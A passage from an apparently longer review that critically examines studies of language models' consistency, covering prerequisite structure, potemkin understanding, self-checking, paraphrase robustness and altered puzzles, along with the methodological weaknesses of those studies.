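Marking errors matter for the main result as well as for Claude's accuracy. They have nothing to do with the order of mathematical knowledge, so they push PSR toward accuracy, which is the pattern the most accurate models show. Weak models make so many real mistakes that a few marking errors would hardly affect their results. For a strong model, marking errors could be a large share of what the study counts as gaps in its knowledge.

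### Examples in the prompt and overlap between models

Cui and colleagues also tested whether seeing the basics helps a model answer a harder question. They put three solved problems in the prompt and measured the change in accuracy, which they call scaffolding gain. The problems were either prerequisites of the question, problems that used the same skill, problems similar in meaning, or random problems.

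On a test of 1,417 questions, prerequisites raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points for Qwen3-80B and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B, and lowered it by 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. These changes equal seven to ten questions. Problems that used the same skill or were similar in meaning helped more, and random problems often helped as much as prerequisites. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on matching patterns in the prompt than on an ordered body of knowledge.

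This is weak evidence for that conclusion. A solved problem of the same kind shows the method, which would probably help a student more than a reminder of earlier material. Prerequisites should mainly help learners who haven't mastered them, and Qwen3-80B already answered most of them correctly. No students took this test, so we don't know whether their results would have differed from the models' results.

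The last comparison tests whether a stronger learner knows everything a weaker one knows. The raw overlap between two learners is the number of questions both got right, divided by the number the weaker one got right. Suppose the weaker learner gets 80 of 100 questions right, the stronger gets 90, and they have 75 correct answers in common. The raw overlap is 75/80, or 0.94. This is only slightly above the 0.90 expected if their errors were unrelated, since they would then share about 80 × 90 / 100 = 72 correct answers.

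The normalized overlap corrects for this:

normalized overlap = (shared − expected) / (weaker learner's total − expected)

In the example it is (75 − 72) / (80 − 72), or 0.375. Chance would produce a value of 0, and a value of 1 means the stronger learner got everything right that the weaker one did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini had a normalized overlap of 0.38. Given their accuracies, this means one was right and the other wrong on about 17% of the questions, compared with 26% if their errors were unrelated. The open models overlapped more with each other, perhaps because they learned from similar text. The three groups of students overlapped almost completely, but pooling the students in each group had already removed individual differences.

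Low overlap between the two models is not evidence that either one's knowledge is incoherent, with prerequisites missing for questions it answers correctly. In Knowledge Space Theory, two learners can be in valid states that only partly overlap, like the children who learned subtraction first and those who learned multiplication first. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same accuracy, so there was no reason to expect either one's knowledge to contain the other's. The low overlap does mean that a user can't assume two models with similar scores will succeed on the same questions.

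### Should human prerequisites apply to models?

Cui and colleagues treat prerequisites as a standard for any reasoner because they see the order as part of mathematics itself. That reasoning is convincing for John's bedrooms and windows, where the easy problem is part of the hard one. Even there, a solver need not carry out every step each time. Adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding sevens, but we expect them to be able to add sevens if asked. The standard should therefore require a solver to have the simpler ability, even if the solution didn't use it.

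Some of the New York links, by contrast, may only reflect a convenient order of teaching. A model could also reach a result by a route outside the curriculum, as in the example where b or c could lead to d. Doignon and Falmagne describe building the structure for a single subject as enormously demanding, and they rely on large amounts of student data to do it. Researchers could do something similar for models by looking for successes that reliably occur together across many questions and runs. A model whose abilities followed a stable order would be predictable even if that order differed from ours.

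PSR is useful to users even if models don't need the same prerequisites as humans. People who see a model solve a hard problem tend to assume it can handle the basics, because that is usually true of people. PSR measures how often this assumption holds. For Claude, it held about 85% of the time, which is close to Claude's overall accuracy.

Cui and colleagues tested eight models, which did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well answer nearly all of the questions correctly, which would bring their PSR close to 1 however their knowledge is structured. Testing their coherence would require harder material than the New York standards, which end with high school. The study covered only mathematics, and Cui and colleagues expect a reliable order of prerequisites to be harder to establish in subjects where the dependencies are less explicit.

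## Explaining a concept and using it

Outside mathematics, it is often hard to say which questions depend on which others. Testers can avoid this problem by asking a model to define a concept and then checking whether it can use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues did this with seven models from 2024 and early 2025. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to rhyme when writing in it. When they showed the model its own text, it correctly classified the words as not rhyming.

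### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy, which leads people to continue something because of what they have already spent on it). Each model defined all 32 concepts. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%. A correct definition served as the keystone set, the evidence that would normally convince an examiner that a person understands the concept.

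The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In classification, a model saw an example and had to say whether it was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change a text so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

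The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would stand for guessing. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time.

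Only the classification rate was doubled, so only that rate must be halved to get the share of tasks the models failed. They failed about 40% of the generation and editing tasks. The published standard errors confirm this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation rate of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.08, which is right for an undoubled rate based on about 30 answers. Doubling makes classification appear to have the most errors, when it had the fewest.

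### Were the tasks fair?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the psychological biases it had defined correctly, but it misclassified 31% of the examples it was shown. All seven models did much better at writing examples than the classification results would suggest.

The classification examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through the freelancing site Upwork labeled each post for two biases, with each label decided by a majority of three. The posts are hard cases because deciding whether a stranger's account of a quarrel shows "naive cynicism" takes judgment, and people who understand the concept could disagree. If Mancoridis and colleagues had asked a fourth psychologist to label the posts, we would know how often someone who understands the biases disagrees with the majority.

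In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL classified most examples correctly but failed every generation task for concepts they had defined correctly. These tasks required more than an example of the concept. In one, the model had to build a 3×3 payoff table with a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where no player can do better without making another worse off. A model could therefore understand the concept and still get the numbers wrong.

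At least one condition seems impossible to meet. About half the prompts for a symmetric game required every payoff in the table to be unique across both players, but in a symmetric game both players have the same possible payoffs, so the numbers have to repeat. This could have affected at most 7 of the 63 game theory answers, but each model gave only nine, so one bad prompt can noticeably change a model's results.

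No people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how many of the failures were of that kind. The small benefit from longer keystone sets is also hard to interpret, because a model had to get all ten further questions right to count as understanding the concept. A model with 90% accuracy on each question would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

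### Does a model accept its own examples?

A person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write incorrect haiku and judge them correct. To find out whether models had stable misunderstandings like this one, Mancoridis and colleagues told nine models, including two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example of the concept.

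The self-contradiction score is the share of cases in which a model's two answers conflict, again doubled so that 1 means chance. The average score was 0.22, which means that models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini (1.5% of cases) to 0.64 for GPT-4o (32%). Stable misunderstandings therefore can't explain all of the models' mistakes.

The test needs no answer key, and a model can't pass it by approving everything, because it would then contradict itself on all the non-examples. But a contradiction doesn't show whether the writing or the checking went wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, meaning it contradicted itself 52% of the time, though it had misclassified only 21% of the game theory examples in the main experiment. If it had made writing and checking errors independently, each 21% of the time, it would have contradicted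 itself in about a third of cases. Some of the additional contradictions may come from the test itself, perhaps from how the model read the request for a non-example.

### The automated lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a method that works for any subject and needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. If the answer is correct, the model writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions. It should accept the original and reject the altered one, and any other grade counts as a potemkin.

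The average rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. The table gives undoubled results for both tests.

| Model | Contradicted its own example | Gave an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
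| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |

They call the result a lower bound on potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the model graded a correct answer as wrong. The method misses every case where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it. The true number of mistakes should therefore be at least as high as the number of unexpected grades.

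This works as a bound on mistakes of any kind if the questions have clear answers, but it is less convincing as a bound on misunderstandings. The models wrote the questions, some of which may be ambiguous. The model was prompted to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so strict grading could reject a right answer over a loosely worded explanation. A model could also fail to plant a real error, or overlook one through carelessness.

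The bound also does not apply to the share of questions that a model answers wrongly. If a model answered wrongly 19% of the time and, independently, graded wrongly 19% of the time, the grade would be unexpected in about 31% of cases.

The two tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the highest self-contradiction scores and the lowest rate of unexpected grades, while o3-mini almost never contradicted itself but gave unexpected grades a third of the time. One likely reason is that a model can choose an easy example when it writes its own, but must find a subtle mistake when it grades an altered answer. Even if o3-mini had answered every question correctly, accepting all its original answers and overlooking two-thirds of the planted errors would have given it a published rate of about 0.66, which is the rate it got. Mancoridis and colleagues give one combined figure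 for original and altered answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Generating versus checking

Other researchers had already found that models reject answers they have generated. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found low consistency between the answers models generated and their judgments of those answers, even in the best models of the time. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that, unlike in people, a model's ability to generate text or images may not depend on a matching ability to understand them, and found support for this in language and vision.

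Developers can train a model to be more consistent between generating answers and checking them. The 2023 work on generator-validator consistency did so on six tasks without labeled data, and the models also got better at generating, checking or both. *RankAlign* (2025) uses a stricter standard, that the scores a model gives when generating and when checking should rise and fall together across all candidate answers. Training the checking side to follow the generating side reduced the gap by 31.8% on average and worked better than the reverse.

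Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the self-check with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts from benchmark questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when checking their own examples and 0.67 when checking their own non-examples. Those figures correspond to self-contradiction scores of 0.11 and 0.33. Their average is 0.22, the same as in 2025.

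The new tests used different concepts and prompts, so the results don't show that nothing had changed. GPT-4o had the worst self-contradiction score in 2025 but showed almost perfect agreement on several of the new tests. This may be partly because the consistent answer was always "yes" in ten of the twelve new tests. For instance, after writing a non-example, a model had to say whether the text was an invalid example. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from this tendency to agree.

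In one test, the models had to give a correct answer with a key step missing from the reasoning, and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They did no better than chance, averaging −0.08. In systems where a model reviews its own work, it could therefore approve an explanation that leaves out a safety warning.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical benchmark. But they compared only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The link across models also became much weaker when they left out the test of incomplete reasoning. The result is a reason not to choose a medical model by its self-consistency, but it is weak evidence that consistency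 causes harm.

### A similar test on 2026 models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the potemkin design to newer models and to rules that the models had to work out for themselves. It used ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In the standard test, the solver applies the rule to one new grid.

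They added five other uses of the same rule. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Programs graded the answers, which avoided the disputes over labels that affected the Reddit posts.

The table compares success on the standard test with success on all five added uses across 400 public puzzles. The last two columns use counts that Beger and colleagues report, and include only puzzles where the model's program was correct on the puzzle's own examples. These columns are the closest equivalent to the 2025 potemkin rates, but they are not doubled.

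| Model | Standard test | All five uses | Pairs misjudged after a correct program | Invented pairs wrong after a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 3% | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 7% | 18% |

The standard score poorly predicted how well a model could use a rule in other ways. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score but passed all five uses on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax M2.5.

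Passing five tests is harder than passing one, so some drop was inevitable. GPT-5.4 passed each use 74% to 85% of the time. If its successes had been unrelated, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles. It actually passed all five on 47%, because a model that passes one use of an easy puzzle will probably pass the others.

Much of the remaining inconsistency is ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues then retested it on 20 puzzles it had passed. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when they tried each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when they tried a single use five times. When they left out the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repeating the same task would therefore have exposed most of these failures.

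They also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is partly expected, because a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The two could agree only when the program fit the puzzle's own examples but departed from the intended rule elsewhere. Still, the figure shows that most of these wrong answers contradicted a rule the model had just written down correctly, rather than coming from consistent use of a slightly different rule.

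The public puzzles may have been in the models' training data. On 50 new puzzles, the models scored between 17% and 64% on the standard test and only 1% to 8% on all five uses. These models ran with low reasoning effort, and more might have helped, since Claude's score for all five uses on the public puzzles fell from 38% to 22% without reasoning. Beger and colleagues did not run a formal study with people. They kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague could solve the standard version, which does not show that people could do the other five tasks. Many people who understand a rule could not write a program for it.

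The models were worst at spotting mistakes made by people. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong grids. Such grids often come from applying a related but incorrect rule, so they look more plausible than randomly damaged ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues published their data, so the original 32 concepts would be easy to test again. Until someone does so with the strongest models of late 2026, the rates of 0.55 and 0.40 describe an older generation of models.

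### Classes, causes and influences

Knowing a general fact should help with particular cases. If people can breathe, then dentists can breathe. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that the language models tested were inconsistent in judging the plausibility of events as the things involved became more general or more specific. A model could rate an event as plausible for a class but not for its members, or the reverse. This part of the thesis first appeared in 2021 and used models such as RoBERTa, which are far weaker than current ones, so it doesn't show that the problem persists.

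A model can also follow a set of rules correctly without being able to say which inputs mattered. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gave models the complete rules of simple machines and a record of what each machine had done. In one example, a program manages proposed changes to software. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, both of which are necessary for the change to go to review. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input makes any difference because a change in review can only move on to being merged.

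DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of the steps right when it simulated the machines. When it had to name the inputs necessary for an outcome, it was right on only 32.1% of the steps where at least one input mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, scored 82.6% and 32.8% on the same two tasks. Most wrong answers included the necessary inputs but added unnecessary ones, including more than 94% of the errors by models that did not reason at length first and 75% to 84% of the errors by those that did.

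The comparison is not quite fair, because the second task takes more work. To find out whether an input was necessary, a model has to change it, run the machine again and compare the results, possibly many times. A person who could follow the rules might also struggle with this, so the gap may reflect the amount of work more than a failure to understand the machine. The gap is still a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to find the cause of a software fault.

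Holzer and colleagues argue that models can learn this skill. After training on their examples and some general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 15.2% on the steps where an input mattered. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since unreadable answers scored zero and the model also scored zero on simulation before this training.

Models can be just as unreliable about what influenced their own answers. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much removing a word from a prompt changed a model's predictions, then asked the model whether that word was relevant. Qwen models denied the relevance of 31% to 80% of the influential words, depending on the model and the test, and Gemma models denied the relevance of 11% to 46%. Some of these denials may be correct, because a detail can be irrelevant to the problem and still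 sway the answer, as it can with people. But users can't rely on these models to tell them whether such a detail affected the answer.

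## Asking the same question in other words or with changed details

Irrelevant words can sway a model's answer, so a benchmark score may depend partly on how the questions are worded. Researchers check this by rewording questions without changing their meaning. They also change details such as names and numbers to see whether a model can solve a kind of problem or only the published version of it. Rewording usually leaves a model's overall score about the same, even though many individual answers change. The results of tests with changed details are more disputed, and most of those tests used models that are now old.

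### How the questions were reworded

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, while GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. The samples ranged from 152 questions for MATH-500 to 1,129 for SimpleQA. Four of the models came from OpenAI, and the newest of these was GPT-4.1. The other nine were smaller open models, including six sizes of Qwen3. All 13 models came out before 2026.

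GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, following tips such as "reorder the clauses" or "sound more formal". The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining version still posed the same problem, and a second model checked that the original and the new version implied each other. On GSM8K, this left about eight rewordings per question. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic process on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

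The models ran without random sampling. Their answers could still vary slightly between runs, as with the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman, so a few of the changes may not have been caused by the wording.

### How a score can stay the same while answers change

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and three others.

| Question | Original wording | Second | Third | Fourth |
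|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The model scores 60% in each wording, but the first question is the only one it always gets right. A tester who compared only the scores would miss this and conclude that wording makes no difference. The model's accuracy in every wording, the share of questions it gets right in all of them, is 20%, while its accuracy in any wording, the share it gets right at least once, is 100%. The reliability gap is the difference between these two figures, here 80 percentage points.

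The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result in the original wording differs from the most common result across wordings. These differ for questions 2 and 3, so the rate is 40%. Four of the five questions have conflicting results.

The real results were a milder version of this. Average accuracy across wordings was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had both the highest mismatch rate (23%) and the largest share of questions with conflicting results (48%), both on mathematics.

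GPT-4.1's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions barely changed with rewording because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording, and its most common answer across wordings was correct for 38.4%. Between the two measures, it lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46.

The mismatch rate for factual questions partly reflects a model's willingness to guess, because Faghih and colleagues sorted those answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. If a model answers one wording of a question incorrectly and says it doesn't know when given another, that counts as a mismatch. Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all its mismatches were of this kind and reveal very little about what it knows.

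### Facts compared with mathematics

The table gives GPT-4.1's results on all four benchmarks. For the mathematics sets, the paper reports two different figures for accuracy in every wording, so the table includes both.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Any wording | Every wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
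| GSM8K | 94.0% | 96.5% | 70.0% or 87.2% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% or 88.1% | 4.9% |

GPT-4.1 was more stable on mathematics, at least by the mismatch rate, possibly because a word problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question requires the model to recall something from training. The reliability gap was 24 points on SimpleQA and 27 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K it was either 9 or 27 points, depending on which figure is right, so it's unclear whether the gap is smaller for mathematics.

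A correct answer in one wording was still good evidence of correct answers in others. When GPT-4.1 got a SimpleQA question right in the original wording, its most common answer across wordings was also right 89% of the time. On GSM8K the figure was 98%. But GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in at least one other wording for about a third of the SimpleQA questions it got right in the original wording, which is a concern for users who need the right answer every time.

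Faghih and colleagues interpret the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording as a measure of what it knows but can't always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when a question has many possible answers, as "What is the capital of France?" does. But a model may have narrowed the answer down to two or three candidates, and nine wordings give it nine chances to name the right one. The reliability gap also tends to grow with the number of wordings, so it isn't comparable between studies that used different numbers of them.

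Some of the instability in mathematics probably comes from faulty rewordings. On GSM8K, the human checkers disagreed with the automatic process on 7.6% of the pairs. If that share of rewordings were faulty and the faults were spread randomly, nearly half of questions with eight rewordings would have at least one faulty version, though many faults would not change the answer. Average accuracy on GSM8K also fell by three to six points for all 13 models, both strong and weak, as faulty questions would cause.

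When a second, stronger model also had to approve each rewording, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The rates for the weaker models changed much less in proportion, with Llama 3 8B's, for example, falling from 13.7% to 13.1%. Wording clearly affects weak models' answers to mathematics questions, but for strong models the effect is small enough that the measured rate depends heavily on the quality of the rewordings. Real users vary their wording more than these tests did, which could make answers less stable in practice.

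### Larger models and written-out reasoning

Between the smallest and largest of the six Qwen3 models (0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts), the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% to 4.1% on GSM8K and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA it rose from 9.1% to 15.0%. The smallest model declined to answer 90% of the SimpleQA questions, which made its responses very consistent.

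Written-out reasoning lowered the mismatch rate for all six model sizes on TruthfulQA and both mathematics sets. For the largest model, the rate on MATH-500 fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. But on SimpleQA, reasoning raised the rate for four of the six sizes, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 4.2% to 3.8%. A model can work out a sum by reasoning, but usually not an obscure fact it never learned. The scored questions also differed somewhat between the two modes. On TruthfulQA, the largest model's results cover 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

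### Letting the model reword the question

A model that can answer a question in one wording but not another might do better if it tries several wordings itself, which Faghih and colleagues call self-paraphrasing. They prompted each model to write several versions of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer or say that it didn't know. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers this way. The table shows four of the seven.

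| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

GPT-3.5 got more questions right mainly because it attempted many more. It gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional correct one, and the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. This makes it a worse source of facts for most purposes. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions, and its share of correct attempts rose from 45% to 49%.

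Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, but its gain was just 2.4 points on a limited sample. A control prompt that only encouraged guessing would show how much of the improvement came from the rewordings. The method also makes every answer longer and more expensive.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Rewording a published problem may not reveal that a model has memorized it, because the model may still recognize the problem and the answer hasn't changed. Testers can avoid this by changing a detail that affects the answer.

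Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the details of 11 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, and called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. In one, the models had to add in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 25 + 36 makes 62 instead of 61. Others swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, or used a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero.

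The researchers also checked whether each model had understood the new rule, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity mattered. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's scores on the original and changed tasks but did not close it.

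The models still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and those that were good at the usual version tended to be better at the changed one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both memorize and reason, and that ordinary tests remain useful. They also acknowledge that some changed tasks may be harder in themselves. For example, a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which takes an extra step. These results describe models from 2023 and are best treated as a historical record.

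### Alice's brothers and sisters

Changing only the numbers in a problem avoids the difficulty of unfamiliar rules. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a short puzzle in which they asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

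Four versions of the question used different small numbers, and each was run at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4 answered 48% correctly on average, but it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely, and many other models scored close to zero on all four.

The models could answer three control questions about the same families: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. They could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps to answer the original question.

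Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorized the puzzle, which they had published in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly every version, including one with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a similar unpublished puzzle that featured both Alice and Bob. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, its answers to that puzzle went from almost all wrong to almost all correct, but it still failed the unpublished one.

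The training experiment shows that memorization can produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that this happened with Claude, since one month left little time for the puzzle to enter its training data. Claude might instead have handled the original puzzle through better reasoning and found the version with two named siblings harder.

Reasoning models did better, but some still did poorly. On a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A smaller model trained on its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 94% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this puzzle and two harder ones, and their results varied little when the numbers in the puzzles changed. The study includes no models newer than 2025, and all the puzzles are closely related, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

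### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, covers a wider range of problems. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The strongest models were less affected, though, and GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

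They also emphasized how much scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Chance could explain this gap, because a model with an 80% chance of solving any question, whatever numbers it contained, would typically have scores spanning about 18 points across 50 such sets. The spread therefore adds little to an 80% score, which already shows that the model sometimes fails.

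In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test with 20 of the open models. Their analysis took into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought was not a problem. After adjusting for this, Długosz and colleagues found that the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

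That doesn't prove the other models were unaffected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably. For two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Their work weakens the original claim about language models in general. But all the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none was recent, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

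In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and this had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on problems like this, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. School problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, so some people might subtract the five as well, and testing people on the same problems would show how many do.

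### Altered riddles and models from 2026

More recently, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) used riddles to test nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

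The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way. The nine models were right on 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions, and every model did worse on the altered versions. The 100 people tested did better on the altered versions, with 80.5% right compared with 50.5% on the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and got 91% right overall, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

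To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence of memorization than a drop in score, because it links the failures to the riddles the models remembered.

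The comparison with people is less informative than it looks because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no remembered solution to mislead them. Someone who knows the joke about the horse might also answer too quickly. Both versions of the riddle end by asking how this is possible, which suggests a trick.

The models all answered without extended reasoning, and their instructions were to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. With extended reasoning, their answers might reflect that the cowboy leaves on Monday. But reasoning does not always prevent this kind of failure. GPT-5.4 did much worse in Jiang and Zhai's test when some of the statements were reversed, even at high reasoning effort.

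### Unstable answers and incompatible answers

Tests that reword a question can show that a model's answer depends on the wording, and tests that change the details can show that the model has memorized a problem, provided the new version is no harder. Neither kind of test is designed to check whether answers to different questions are compatible. For example, a model could answer consistently however it is asked for a composer's year of birth, year of death and age at death, even if the three numbers are incompatible.

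The puzzle about Alice comes closest to testing this, because one of its control questions has the same answer as the puzzle. If Alice has six sisters, there are seven girls in the family, and her brother has seven sisters. Some models nearly always counted the girls correctly but nearly always got the number of the brother's sisters wrong, so their two answers about the same family could not both be true. Nezhurina and colleagues used the control question to find out why models failed the puzzle, but comparing the two answers for each family would also measure how often a model contradicts itself.

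## Whether a model's separate answers fit together

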